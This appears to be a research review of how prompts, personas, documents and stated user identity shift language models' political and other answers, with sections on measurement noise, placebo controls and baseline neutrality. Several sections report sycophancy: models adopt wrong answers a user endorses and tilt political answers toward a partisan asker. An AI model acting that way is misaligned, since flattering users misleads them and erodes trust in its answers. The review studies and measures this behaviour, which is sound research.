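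The free-text results don't have this problem, and the effects in the open models were larger there, from 1.02 to 2.21 points. But a judge may score a reply as more political simply because it discusses the premise the model was given.

Wording and premises on the "pro" side moved answers by 0.74 points from the survey baseline, while those on the "anti" side moved them by only 0.23. The researchers suggest that a model's baseline stance may affect how it responds. But if the models already lean toward the liberal positions that mostly make up the "pro" side, they had less room to move that way, which would make the "pro" shift smaller, not larger. The difference could also arise because the survey questions and the treatment questions differ in more than their slant. Comparing the two slanted versions with each other avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the baseline.

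### Documents the model has only read

A document can shift a model's answer without addressing the question. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) asked eight models to choose between a more cautious and a less cautious option in workplace decisions. Before some of the decisions, the models read an account of things going wrong, such as defects and delays, or of things going well. Without an account, they chose the less cautious option 43% of the time. On average, negative accounts lowered this rate by 25 percentage points and positive ones raised it by 25. For GPT-5.6 Sol, negative accounts lowered it by 50 points.

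These shifts are not necessarily mistakes, since reports of defects might be a fair reason for caution. Zheng and colleagues therefore used tasks with a fixed correct answer as well. Five open models had to pick the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, after reading reviews that discussed only irrelevant features such as packaging. Praise for the wrong product raised the probability of choosing it by 19 percentage points, and criticism raised it by 17. The models were apparently responding far more to the mention of a product than to the content of the review. Neither evidence nor a tendency to please the reviewer would explain this.

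Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied much longer contexts in three stages. They asked a model a set of questions, had it complete a task that filled its context with text, and asked the same questions again. They recorded *stated belief*, a choice between two opposing statements, and *behaviour*, an action that implies a position. In one scenario the model uses simulated tools to process applications at a border checkpoint, and denying entry to an applicant without documents counts as support for stricter immigration controls. (It could equally count as following the checkpoint's rules.)

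Two of the tasks were meant to change the model's position. In a debate, two models argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma or of whether to answer a potentially unsafe request. In the persuasion task, one model spent ten rounds trying to win over another with a single technique, such as facts or appeals to empathy. The other two tasks had no persuasive aim. For reading, the model summarised one of 14 political texts of up to 80,000 words, by writers from Edmund Burke to Karl Marx, and then answered 51 policy questions. For research, it searched the web for material about the same texts. The table shows the percentage of answers or actions that changed:

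| Model | Debate: belief | Debate: behaviour | Reading: belief | Reading: behaviour | Research: belief | Research: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |
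| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |

Persuasion with facts changed 72.7% of GPT-5's stated beliefs, and the other four techniques changed 61 to 66%. Claude's stated beliefs changed in 15 to 29% of cases. Stated beliefs mostly changed in the first few rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. Research had less effect than reading, probably because the research agent collected short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books.

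According to the paper's abstract, Grok's 27.2% shift followed texts from the opposing position, but the figure is an average over all 14 texts. The seven conservative texts changed 34% of Grok's choices on average, and the seven progressive ones changed 20%.

To find out what in the texts mattered, Geng and colleagues masked the sentences in a few of them that were most closely related to each of ten policy questions. Grok changed 90% of its answers to these questions when given the full conservative texts, and at least 83% with up to 200 sentences masked. The researchers conclude that the broad framing of a text has more effect than specific information about the topic. But Grok still changed 77% of its answers when it received only the ten most closely related sentences. Either kind of content seems to have been enough to change most of Grok's answers, but it is hard to conclude more without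 an unpolitical text for comparison.

### Would the answers have changed anyway?

Geng and colleagues report no run in which they asked the same questions twice with nothing in between. Some of the changed answers could therefore be ordinary random variation. If a model picks its favoured option with probability *p*, two independent answers to the same question differ with probability

2p(1 − p)

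With *p* at 0.84, this is 27%, as high as Grok's figure after reading. The paper's t-tests do not rule out randomness as the explanation, because they compare the share of changed answers with zero. Any randomness pushes both that share and a Wasserstein distance above zero.

The amount of randomness also varies too much between models for one model's estimate to apply to another. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) had eight models judge the persuasiveness of each argument three times. GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict all three times in 89.8% of cases, while MiniMax-M2.5 did so in only 58.5%.

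Other parts of the data suggest that much of the change in stated beliefs is real. The formula above peaks at 50%, so chance does not easily account for GPT-5's 54.7% after debate, let alone its 72.7% after persuasion. However, the researchers chose questions on which models disagreed, which may have favoured unusual first answers and raised the chance rate somewhat. For reading, the research task serves as an unplanned control because it used the same 51 questions. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers after research, so noise probably explains little of its 13.5% after reading. By the same rough reasoning, noise explains no more than about 11 of Grok's 27 points. Reading also moved answers toward the politics of the text, whether conservative or progressive, which noise would not be expected to do.

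The behaviour figures are less certain. GPT-5 and Claude each changed about 40% of their actions whichever persuasion technique the other model used, and Grok and Gemini changed about a quarter whether they had read a whole book or only done some research. An unreliable measure would also produce rates that hardly depend on the context. Still, behaviour changed more in longer conversations, so at least part of the effect is probably real.

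Random variation causes a less obvious problem in the paper's other measure, a rating from 0 to 100. A change counts as positive if it goes away from the side of the scale on which the model started:

score = (second rating − first rating) if the first rating is below 50
score = (first rating − second rating) if the first rating is above 50

Suppose a model rates a statement 40 half the time and 60 the other half, regardless of context. After a first rating of 40, the second averages 50, for a score of +10. After a first rating of 60, the second also averages 50, and this drop also scores +10 because the sign is flipped for first ratings above 50. The average score is therefore +10, even though the context had no effect. This is regression to the mean. An extreme first measurement tends to be followed by a less extreme one, and here each return to the middle is scored as a success for the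 context. The problem arises only when the ratings fall on both sides of 50. If they varied between 20 and 40, the positive and negative scores would cancel out.

The same score can also hide a real shift. If a progressive book moved every rating 10 points toward the progressive side, the score would be +10 on questions where the model started conservative and −10 where it started progressive. This kind of cancellation might explain why Grok's average score after the seven progressive texts was about −0.2, even though 14 to 28% of its choices flipped. After the conservative texts, its average was +37. An artefact of random first ratings would have raised both averages, so it cannot explain such a large difference.

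### Flattery, evidence or wording?

Even a shift that survives these checks could be caused by sycophancy, legitimate updating, or sensitivity to wording. If the cause is sycophancy, a claim should have more effect when the user makes it than when a stranger does. Legitimate updating depends on the quality of the evidence, whoever supplies it. If an answer changes when neither the evidence nor the user's apparent views have changed, the cause is sensitivity to wording.

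*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) held a claim fixed and varied who made it. The study took multiple-choice questions that four recent OpenAI and Anthropic models answer correctly and added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the user endorsed it than when an unspecified third party did, which is some evidence of sycophancy. But they adopted it far more often when an expert or a reference work endorsed it, and the rate rose with the source's stated accuracy. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly followed the source.

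The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. Shapira and colleagues infer that this behaviour is mostly a general tendency to update on context, with too much weight on what the user says. The test does show that these models are not adjusting their answers to the audience. Approval could still matter, though, because a habit learned from training on human ratings could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

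*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that a wrong answer inserted into the prompt shifted models' answers 91.6% of the time when it had no speaker, compared with 51.3% when one named speaker gave it. A peer-pressure benchmark without this comparison would attribute to social influence an effect that also occurs without a speaker.

Opinion questions are harder, because there is no correct answer and a user's view is barely evidence about whether abortion should be legal. *BASIL* (2025) proposes comparing the change in a model's beliefs with the change that Bayes' rule would prescribe, which doesn't require a known answer. For political opinions, the prescribed change is often unclear. The opinions in the experiment by Fu and colleagues added no facts to the news item, so the shifts they caused are unlikely to be due to new information. The user's argument may still have made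 one side's case more persuasive.

POLI-SHIFT comes closest to isolating wording, but a person who writes "illegal immigrants" also gives a clue to their politics. The resulting shift could be sycophancy toward a user whose views the model has inferred, or could reflect the texts in which the phrase usually appears. An experiment could separate these explanations by attributing the same question to a newspaper or a survey, so that the phrase is no longer evidence of the user's views.

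Changed answers are also ambiguous when a user objects to the model's first answer. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations with and without a single line of pushback to exclude answers that would have changed anyway. They point out that the remaining changes still include both corrected mistakes and abandoned right answers. The ranking of their 11 models when the pushback asserted the opposite answer was also almost unrelated to the ranking when it only questioned the first answer.

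A model that rarely changes its answers may be rejecting good suggestions as well as bad ones. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion only 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, though half of all the suggestions were correct. Even when suggestions came from trustworthy sources, Opus adopted them only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

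## Is the answer to an unmodified prompt neutral?

Most studies of political bias in language models give the model a questionnaire with nothing before the questions and treat the score as the model's own position, much as researchers do when they survey people. This method assumes that an unmodified prompt doesn't influence the answer. If that were true, the baseline profile would show the model's own politics, and every steered profile would be a departure from them.

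### Making a model choose

The first serious doubts concerned the answer format. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 earlier studies that had given models the Political Compass Test, ten of which pressed the model to pick one of the four options. When they tested ten models of the time without this pressure, four of them, including three of OpenAI's, gave no valid answer to any of the 62 statements, and even the most compliant model answered about three-quarters. In 95% of a sample of the invalid replies, the model emphasised that it could not express an opinion.

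GPT-3.5 answered at least 81% of the statements under more forceful prompts, while GPT-4 still answered almost none, even when the prompt added "or I will lose my job". Röttger and colleagues argue that if researchers have to force a model to take a side, the side it takes is poor evidence of a view it already had. That seems right, but a forced choice still shows what users will get if they demand an answer.

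Small changes in wording also shifted the scores. When GPT-3.5 was told to "state" its opinion rather than asked how it "perceives" a statement, its economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4, on scales from −10 to +10. These two results are further apart than the test's own placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Across ten paraphrases, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, but its overall score always stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant.

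The researchers also asked for free text, such as a blog post with a clear stance. On about a third of the statements, the two models they tested switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing, and they never switched the other way. Röttger and colleagues describe the free-text answers as generally more right-leaning and more libertarian, but perhaps the models just became more likely to disagree with any statement. A left-leaning model mostly agrees with left-wing economic statements, so disagreeing more makes it look more right-wing. Most of the test's social statements are conservative, so disagreeing more makes it look libertarian.

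Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, tried to solve the problem by keeping only stable answers. They took 239 policy statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries and wrote paraphrases, a negation and an opposite of each. They also swapped the order of the answer labels and sampled every prompt 30 times. They counted an answer only if the model switched sides for the negation and the opposite but otherwise always took the same side.

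Ceron and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B answered paraphrases about as consistently as people did, with an agreement score of 0.89 compared with 0.90. Both were much less consistent when statements were negated. A perfectly consistent respondent would reverse every answer and score close to −1, but people scored −0.69 and Llama −0.36. On the answers that passed every test, models matched left-wing parties most often, though the researchers consider this reliable only for models with at least 20 billion parameters. These larger models also favoured law-and-order policies and had no consistent stance on migration. The researchers therefore conclude that the models have political biases but not a consistent worldview.

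### Do newer models have the same problems?

Paraphrasing now seems to matter much less. The neutral lead-ins that Sakhawat and colleagues tried typically moved a model by at most 0.4 points, compared with a shift of 1.7 for GPT-3.5 on the economic scale. *Navigating the digital spectrum* averages over many such variations and still places the larger models in the left-libertarian quadrant. It describes this as a tendency among models that engage with the statements reliably, not as proof that every model has a stable ideology.

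Other details of the format can still have large effects. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, had open models imitate real survey respondents from Chile, France and Brazil and choose between pairs of policy proposals. Swapping the positions of the two proposals changed 12 to 31% of the choices. The prompts gave each respondent's politics as a number on a left–right scale, and labelling the two ends of that scale changed 20 to 28% of Qwen3 32B's choices. Without the labels, the model divided the Chilean proposals into left and right in roughly the opposite way to the real respondents (a correlation of about −0.46). With the labels, the correlation was about +0.40. These prompts test imitation rather than a model's baseline answers, but a researcher could easily overlook such a detail in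 any questionnaire.

Models also still decline to answer when they aren't forced to choose. In Timoneda's conversations with users who had revealed nothing about themselves, five of the six assistants took no position on abortion in at least 98% of their answers, while GPT-5.5 did so in only 2%. A questionnaire that required single-letter answers could have given all six a score.

Changing the kind of question can change which way a model appears to lean. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and, as in earlier work, found that they agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing ones. He then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 real Swiss referenda and asked for a yes or no. One model refused nearly every time, and the other eight were mostly closest to parties of the centre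 and centre-right. On the questionnaire, these eight had matched the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more closely than the centrist Die Mitte, but on the referenda they matched Die Mitte 22 points more closely.

This is good evidence that a lean on abstract questions may not carry over to concrete decisions. However, the referenda allowed only two answers and the questionnaire four, which affects the agreement scores. The referendum results were also public, and GPT-5.4 matched the outcome of 47 of the 48 votes. A model that had learned the results in training would look centrist if centrist parties were usually on the winning side.

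### Changing only who asks

Survey researchers have long known that people adjust their answers to the person interviewing them. Törnberg and Schimmel based their experiment on an analogy with these *interviewer effects*. They suspected that a bare questionnaire also implies an interviewer, and that models adjust their answers to that implied person.

In April 2026, a study tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 with three instruments: the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from Pew's Political Typology quiz, and more than 1,500 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. Each model first answered all 1,643 questions with no added context. It then answered 587 of them, including the 500 panel questions that most divide the parties, under six conditions that differed only in what the asker said about themselves. The models gave 30,990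 answers in total.

All six models leaned left at baseline on all three instruments. On the Political Compass Test, scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), their average scores ranged from −1.23 to −0.42. On the Typology quiz, scored from −1 to +1, they ranged from −0.70 to −0.18. The models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57 to 63% of all panel questions and on 70 to 77% of the 500 most partisan ones.

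The remark from a conservative Republican cut the share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats by 28 to 62 percentage points, to between 14 and 43%. Every model was then closer to Republicans more often than to Democrats. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six models moved right of centre. The matching remark from a progressive Democrat raised the share closer to Democrats by 10 to 17 points, to between 85 and 93%.

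Two milder remarks introduced the asker as a researcher at a think tank, either the progressive Center for American Progress or the conservative Heritage Foundation. They produced the same lopsided pattern on a smaller scale. The last remark introduced the asker as an AI audit researcher from a university, and each model stayed within 5 points of its baseline.

### What answer does the asker expect?

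Törnberg and Schimmel attribute the different effects of the two partisan remarks to what the models assume about an unnamed asker. For the 30 most partisan questions, they had each model name the answer that "the person asking this question wants to hear" and then give its own. The Democrat-coded option is the one whose support among Democrats most exceeds its support among Republicans. With no remark, the models said the asker wanted the Democrat-coded option 75% of the time and the Republican-coded one 11% of the time. They chose the Democrat-coded option 87% of the time after the progressive remark and 19% after the conservative one.

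In a separate test, the models described the person most likely to be asking the questions. Of 353 descriptions, 94% mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, and 91% cited the multiple-choice format as evidence. Törnberg and Schimmel point out that people often think of academics as left-leaning. On their account, part of the measured left lean comes from the models adapting their answers to this imagined asker, and the progressive remark changes little because the models already answer as if the asker leans left.

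The 75% figure does not show that expectations cause the answers. A model that treats the Democrat-coded option as the best answer may also predict that a researcher wants to hear the best answer, in which case the lean would produce the expectation. Törnberg and Schimmel warn that a model's report about its reasoning may not match the computation behind its answer. The models also rated the default asker's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), which is almost exactly the midpoint. If the default asker is a centrist, it is unclear why accommodating that person would shift the models' answers to the left.

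Telling the models that a university researcher is asking doesn't settle the matter either. The answers should stay the same if the models already assume this, but also if they ignore who is asking unless the remark mentions politics.

Ordinary people make a better test. Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the asker as a student doing civics homework, a retiree filling in a mailed survey or "an ordinary American answering a survey". They used the same 30 questions and measured how far the answers were from those of Democrats, on a scale from 0 to 1:

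| Who asks | Average distance from Democrats | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 0.188 | −0.067 |
| Student | 0.248 | −0.008 |
| Nobody described | 0.255 | |
| Retiree | 0.288 | +0.032 |
| Ordinary American | 0.290 | +0.035 |
| Conservative Republican | 0.724 | +0.469 |

Replacing the academic with a retiree moved the answers only about 7% as far as the conservative remark did. If the models leaned left mainly to please a left-leaning academic, the replacement should have removed much of the lean. GPT-5 is a partial exception, because the "ordinary American" moved its answers by 0.143, or 22% as far as the conservative remark did. The average shift for the other five models was close to zero.

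Törnberg and Schimmel give two possible explanations for the small rightward shifts. The retiree and the ordinary American may seem slightly conservative, or answers to the bare prompt may be slightly to the left of answers to a truly nonpartisan one. Under either explanation, most of the baseline lean does not depend on an imagined academic.

Perhaps the models give left-leaning answers to please anyone who reveals no politics. This would produce the same answers as a left lean unrelated to pleasing the asker, and varying the asker's nonpolitical details could not distinguish the two. An experiment might distinguish them by training a model to be less sycophantic, without using political material, and checking whether its answers to the bare questionnaire moved toward the centre.

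### A description or an instruction?

Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that the conservative remark may also work partly as an instruction. According to Fu and colleagues, Batzner and colleagues (2025) distinguish "I am" statements, which describe the user, from "You are" statements, which assign the model a role. Strictly speaking, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" describes the user, but prompts often use the same opening to assign a role, as in "As an experienced editor, review this paragraph". A model that interpreted the remark as assigning a role would give Republican answers to follow that instruction.

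Törnberg and Schimmel give two reasons why this cannot explain the whole shift. The first is the test of expected answers. With no remark, and so no instruction, the models already picked the Democrat-coded answer as the one the asker wanted. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the conservative remark works by updating this expectation. However, an instruction would have the same effect on the models' reports, because someone who asks for a Republican's answer presumably wants to hear one. The fall from 75% to 19% therefore fits both explanations.

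Their second reason is the 0.80 correlation between baseline lean and rightward shift. They argue that if models were only following instructions, the most left-leaning ones should have resisted the most. But a model that only follows instructions wouldn't resist. Suppose two models start at −0.5 and −1.2 on the Political Compass Test and both play a Republican who scores +0.5. The first moves by 1.0 and the second by 1.7, so the model that started further left moves further even though neither is accommodating the asker.

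The correlation is also partly built in, because the shift is itself calculated from the baseline. If *L* is how far left a model starts and *E* is how far left it ends, the rightward shift is *L* − *E*. Even if the starting and ending positions were completely unrelated and equally spread out, the expected correlation would be

correlation of L with (L − E) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

The observed 0.80 is barely higher. With only six models, its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.98. The matching correlation for the progressive remark (−0.79) has the same weaknesses. It fits Törnberg and Schimmel's claim that models far to the left have little room to move further left, but it does not explain why models move at all.

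The think-tank remarks are better evidence of accommodation to the user. "I'm a researcher at the Heritage Foundation studying policy attitudes" is hard to read as a role for the model, yet it moved the answers to the right. The experiments discussed earlier on users' biographies and casual conversations also found shifts, without wording that could be read as assigning the model a role.

Fu and colleagues provide further evidence that models can treat the user's politics separately from their own role. They gave five models a political persona as well as information about the user. The persona changed the model's starting position but had only a limited effect on how far the user's identity or opinion moved it. If models treated every remark about the user as a role to play, the assigned persona should have largely overridden those remarks. Accommodation is therefore probably real, but we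 cannot tell from Törnberg and Schimmel's main comparison how much of the 28-to-62-point shift it explains.

### How lopsided is the shift?

Törnberg and Schimmel report that the models moved 8 times as far toward the conservative asker as toward the progressive one. Some imbalance is inevitable, because a model that already answers like a Democrat has little steering capacity on that side. How large the imbalance looks depends heavily on the measure:

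| Measure, on the 500 partisan questions | Conservative remark | Progressive remark | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement toward the asker's own party | 0.081 | 0.010 | 8 |
| Change in distance from Democrats, statistical model | 0.147 | 0.011 | 13 |
| Change in distance from Democrats, average of four runs | 0.150 | 0.000 | undefined |
| Change in the share of questions closer to Democrats | 45 points | 13.5 points | 3.3 |
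| The same change as a percentage of the available room | 61% | 51% | 1.2 |

The first three rows are published results. The last two use the midpoints of the published ranges across models, so they are rough. Even so, most of the imbalance disappears once the measure accounts for the available room.

The distances in the first three rows can also fail to show movement to the left. Each model gave a single letter, but Democrats disagree with one another, so no single answer can match them all. Suppose 50% of Democrats strongly agree with a statement, 30% agree, 15% disagree and 5% strongly disagree. A model that answers "agree" is 0.75 steps from them on average, and so is one that answers "strongly agree". A progressive remark could therefore move the answer a full step without changing the distance from Democrats. This may be why the average shift over four runs is zero even though the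 share of questions closer to Democrats clearly rose.

Timoneda's experiment provides little evidence that language models generally accommodate conservatives more. While users were still describing their views on abortion, most of the assistants except Claude and Grok leaned more readily toward liberals. When the users then asked for a direct answer, GPT-5.5 moved almost as far toward strong liberals (1.6 points) as toward strong conservatives (2.0), even though its default answer left about twice as much room to move in the conservative direction. This result covers one topic and a newer model than those Törnberg and Schimmel tested, so it does not refute their result, but it is evidence against treating the 8-to-1 ratio as a general property of language models.

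Limited room explains why the two shifts differ in size, while accommodation and obedience explain why the answers shift at all. All three probably contribute.

### If no prompt is free of cues

A model can't answer without a prompt, and every prompt has a wording, a format and a language. On the Bayesian account of context, all of these are evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing. Deleting the remark about the asker still leaves a list of lettered options and an instruction to reply with one letter, which the models associate with surveys. Adding "I'm an ordinary American" replaces that cue with another. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that researchers can't easily specify neutrality in a prompt, which seems right.

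Prompt effects differ from interviewer effects because a model has no answers between prompts that a better questionnaire could uncover. People have opinions even when no one is interviewing them, and a pollster can reduce the interviewer's influence by letting them fill in a form alone.

Cues differ greatly in strength, and researchers can measure how much each one matters, so a baseline need not be arbitrary. In the newer models, neutral rewording and most nonpolitical askers have small effects, while an openly partisan asker has a large one. A baseline is therefore best treated as a named reference condition, and a study that reports one should specify the questions, the answer format, the language, the model version and whether there was a system prompt. Röttger and colleagues similarly recommend "local rather than global claims" about a model's opinions.

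The left lean is a real finding about how models answer default prompts. It appeared in all six models Törnberg and Schimmel tested, on three instruments. The Political Compass Test may understate the lean because, by their count, 36 of its statements express a right-wing view and only 20 a left-wing one. A respondent who agreed with everything would score about 0.26 to the right of centre.

The lean also appears outside questionnaires. *PoliticsBench* (2026) put eight models through role-played scenarios in four stages and scored them from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Seven averaged between 19 and 39, while Grok showed no statistically significant lean. No model's score moved by more than 8.5 points between the first stage and the last. However, Barmettler's referenda suggest that the lean may not extend to concrete decisions.

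Törnberg and Schimmel recommend that audits vary the asker and report how the results change. To combine those results into a single score, an auditor would need to know how often the model's real users reveal their politics, which outside auditors usually can't find out.

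## Which controls show that the content of the context caused the shift?

A steered profile can differ from the baseline profile for reasons unrelated to the content of the added text. Answers vary from run to run, adding any text may change them, and a longer prompt may change how a model handles the order of the options or how often it refuses. Researchers test these explanations with control runs, which keep the suspected cause but leave out the content.

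*The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) used an unusually full set of controls. A quine is a computer program that prints its own source code, and the researchers tested whether a language model's self-description could similarly reproduce its preferences. Ten models from nine developers each described themselves in about 500 words. The researchers then replaced the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" with each description, both in the model that wrote it and in other models. The models answered 110 two-option questions, such as whether to use a rounded or an exact figure in a headline.

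On average, the descriptions brought other models no closer to the author's answers. But they did change the models' answers, and the controls help explain why.

### A score for agreement

Babu and colleagues measure how closely two sets of answers agree with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = 1 − average over questions of JSD(P, Q)

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − [ H(P) + H(Q) ] / 2

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between *P* and *Q*, the two distributions of answers to a question. *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and *H* is entropy in bits, which is 0 if a model always picks the same option and 1 if it splits evenly between two options.

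Suppose a model always picks option A at baseline but picks it only half the time after reading some text. Averaged over the two conditions, it picks A 75% of the time, and this averaged distribution has an entropy of 0.81. The entropies before and after reading are 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so the divergence is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31. If the answers to nine other questions stay the same, the average divergence is 0.031 and the fidelity is 0.969. If the model had switched completely to option B on the tenth question, the fidelity would be 0.90.

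Unrelated models score about 0.89 against each other, so small differences in fidelity matter.

### Sampling noise

*Test-retest agreement* is how closely a model's answers match its earlier answers to the same prompt. In the Quine Test it averaged 0.979, ranging from 0.959 for GLM-4.5-Air to 0.998 for Llama 3.3 70B. An added text has an effect only if it lowers fidelity below this level.

A low score can also reflect indecision. Most models gave four answers to each question in each run. If a model chose each of those answers by coin toss, its expected fidelity to itself would be only about 0.88. A text that makes a model less decisive therefore also makes its answers noisier. Repeating the baseline would not reveal this added noise, so it makes sense to repeat the steered run too.

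The 0.979 is higher than one should expect in most studies, because the researchers had dropped 90 of 200 candidate questions on which too many models changed their answers when the options were swapped, and had screened the models in a similar way. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), models gave exactly the same answer to a repeated questionnaire item only 70.5% of the time. Their average answers were steadier, correlating at 0.915 across 35 items that appeared in two questionnaires.

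Repeating each question reduces the noise. If *V* is the variance between the true averages being compared and *E* is the variance between repeated answers, then

reliability with n repeats = V / (V + E / n)

*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) applies this to the number of brands that chatbots recommend. Noise made up 16.2% of the variance, so the reliability was 0.84 with one answer per question, 0.91 with two and 0.96 with five. Measuring a shift equally reliably takes more repeats, because a shift is the difference between two noisy averages.

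Another control is to lower the temperature. Bućan and colleagues reran their hardline authoritarian persona on DeepSeek at a temperature of 0.1 instead of 0.7. It still moved the model 41.2 points, compared with 45.8 before, so random sampling did not create the shift. But lowering the temperature does not replace varying the prompt, because according to *Navigating the digital spectrum*, a low temperature can hide variation in the answers while making them more sensitive to details of the prompt.

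### The presence and length of text

*Placebo context* is added text with no bearing on the questions. It shows how much a model's answers move when it reads any text at all. Babu and colleagues used encyclopedic prose about ocean currents and descriptions of everyday scenes. These are the average results for the ten models:

| System prompt | Fidelity to the model's own baseline |
|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant." (retest) | 0.979 |
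| None | 0.960 |
| Ocean currents, 529 words | 0.954 |
| Everyday scenes, 537 words | 0.943 |
| Another model's self-description | 0.926 |
| The model's own self-description | 0.918 |

The placebos show that at most part of the drop from 0.979 to 0.918 came from the model reading about itself. Descriptions of everyday scenes caused a drop more than half as large, and another model's self-description had nearly the same effect as the model's own.

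The remaining difference varies across models. Grok 4.3 fell to 0.843 after reading its own description but stayed at 0.968 after reading the ocean text. Kimi K2.5 moved more after reading about everyday scenes than after reading about itself. Without Grok, the average gap between the everyday scenes and a model's own description narrows from 0.025 to about 0.015. Across all ten models, a model's own description had a significantly larger effect than the ocean text, but the difference between its effect and that of the everyday scenes was not quite significant.

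Each placebo replaced the generic instruction, and removing that instruction had its own effect. Part of the placebo effect may therefore come from the missing instruction rather than the added text. Adding the placebo after the instruction would avoid this problem.

Length had little effect on the average scores, which stayed between 0.942 and 0.954 for placebo texts of about 100, 500 and 2,000 words. Bućan and colleagues tested length with a neutral 228-word persona called "The Reflective Inquirer". It moved DeepSeek only 3.94 points, some of which is probably noise, while the four hardline personas moved it 37.78 points on average. The contrast is convincing for DeepSeek, but they did not run this control on their other six models, all of which moved more than DeepSeek under political personas.

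The neutral persona matches a political persona better than text about ocean currents would, because both personas describe an outlook. Babu and colleagues acknowledge a mismatch in their own placebos. The self-descriptions are in the first person and often contain instructions, while the placebos have neither feature, so the extra effect of the self-descriptions may not come from the identity described.

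A closely matched placebo can also show that irrelevant details cause part of the shift. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) adds underlying predispositions to demographic personas to bring the correlations between their survey answers closer to those of real people. This reduced the error in the correlations from 2.51 to about 1.7. Adding hobbies and routines instead, as a placebo, reduced it to 2.10, about half of the improvement. The paper concludes that the gain is not due to prompt length. The predispositions clearly helped more than the placebo, but these figures suggest that they did not cause the whole gain.

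In *FinPersona-Bench* (2026), repeating an irrelevant notice (the placebo) to a simulated financial agent had a small but detectable effect (p = 0.041). Reminders of the agent's assigned persona had much larger effects, but in opposite directions for different personas, so the pooled average did not change significantly. Researchers should therefore compare each persona with the placebo separately.

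Even a shift in the expected direction should be compared with the shift caused by a placebo, such as unrelated prose. When models in the Quine Test read another model's self-description, the probability of choosing a given option changed by 0.119 on average. It changed by 0.094 after unrelated prose and by 0.044 between two runs of the baseline. The self-description moved answers slightly toward those of the model that wrote it, but unrelated prose moved them about 60% as far in the same direction. Babu and colleagues suggest that any disturbance may pull extreme probabilities toward the middle, where the other model's answers tend to be.

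### Questions that should not move

A placebo pairs irrelevant text with relevant questions, but researchers can also do the reverse and ask questions that the steering context should not affect. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed whether a simulated user liked risk, then asked which colour of phone case the user would choose. The choice often changed, even when the prompt stated that the user had no colour preference. The study used 477 artificial scenarios, which included other pairings such as patience and sound. Across five open models, 38 to 76% of these unrelated choices shifted by more than 15 percentage points.

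In almost every case, the choice shifted in the same direction with and without the statement of no preference, so the shift is not random disturbance, and the models appear to associate taking risks with vivid colours. A shift on a control question may therefore be a side effect of the content. If a placebo shifts the same question just as much, general disturbance is the better explanation.

### Wording

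A persona might also change answers because of its exact phrasing. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, addressed this by comparing 162 personas with "a helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it. Because the paraphrases all mean the same thing, differences between the answers they produce show how sensitive a model is to wording. The researchers tested seven models, now old, on knowledge questions, social bias, attitudes and ratings of offensive tweets.

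The real personas produced more varied results than the paraphrases throughout, and the paraphrases mostly stayed close to the results without any persona. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-3.5's accuracy differed by 38.6 percentage points between its best and worst personas. (The gap between best and worst is not a fair comparison by itself, because 162 results would span a range about 30% wider than 30 results even if they differed only by normally distributed noise. The variance does not have this problem.)

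A significant effect of persona does not by itself show that the persona's content shifted the answers, because rewording a prompt can have a significant effect too. On the attitude questionnaires, the choice of persona had a significant effect in 44 of 49 combinations of model and attitude, and the choice of paraphrase for "helpful assistant" had a significant effect in 35 of them. The evidence for an effect of content is that answers varied more across personas than across paraphrases.

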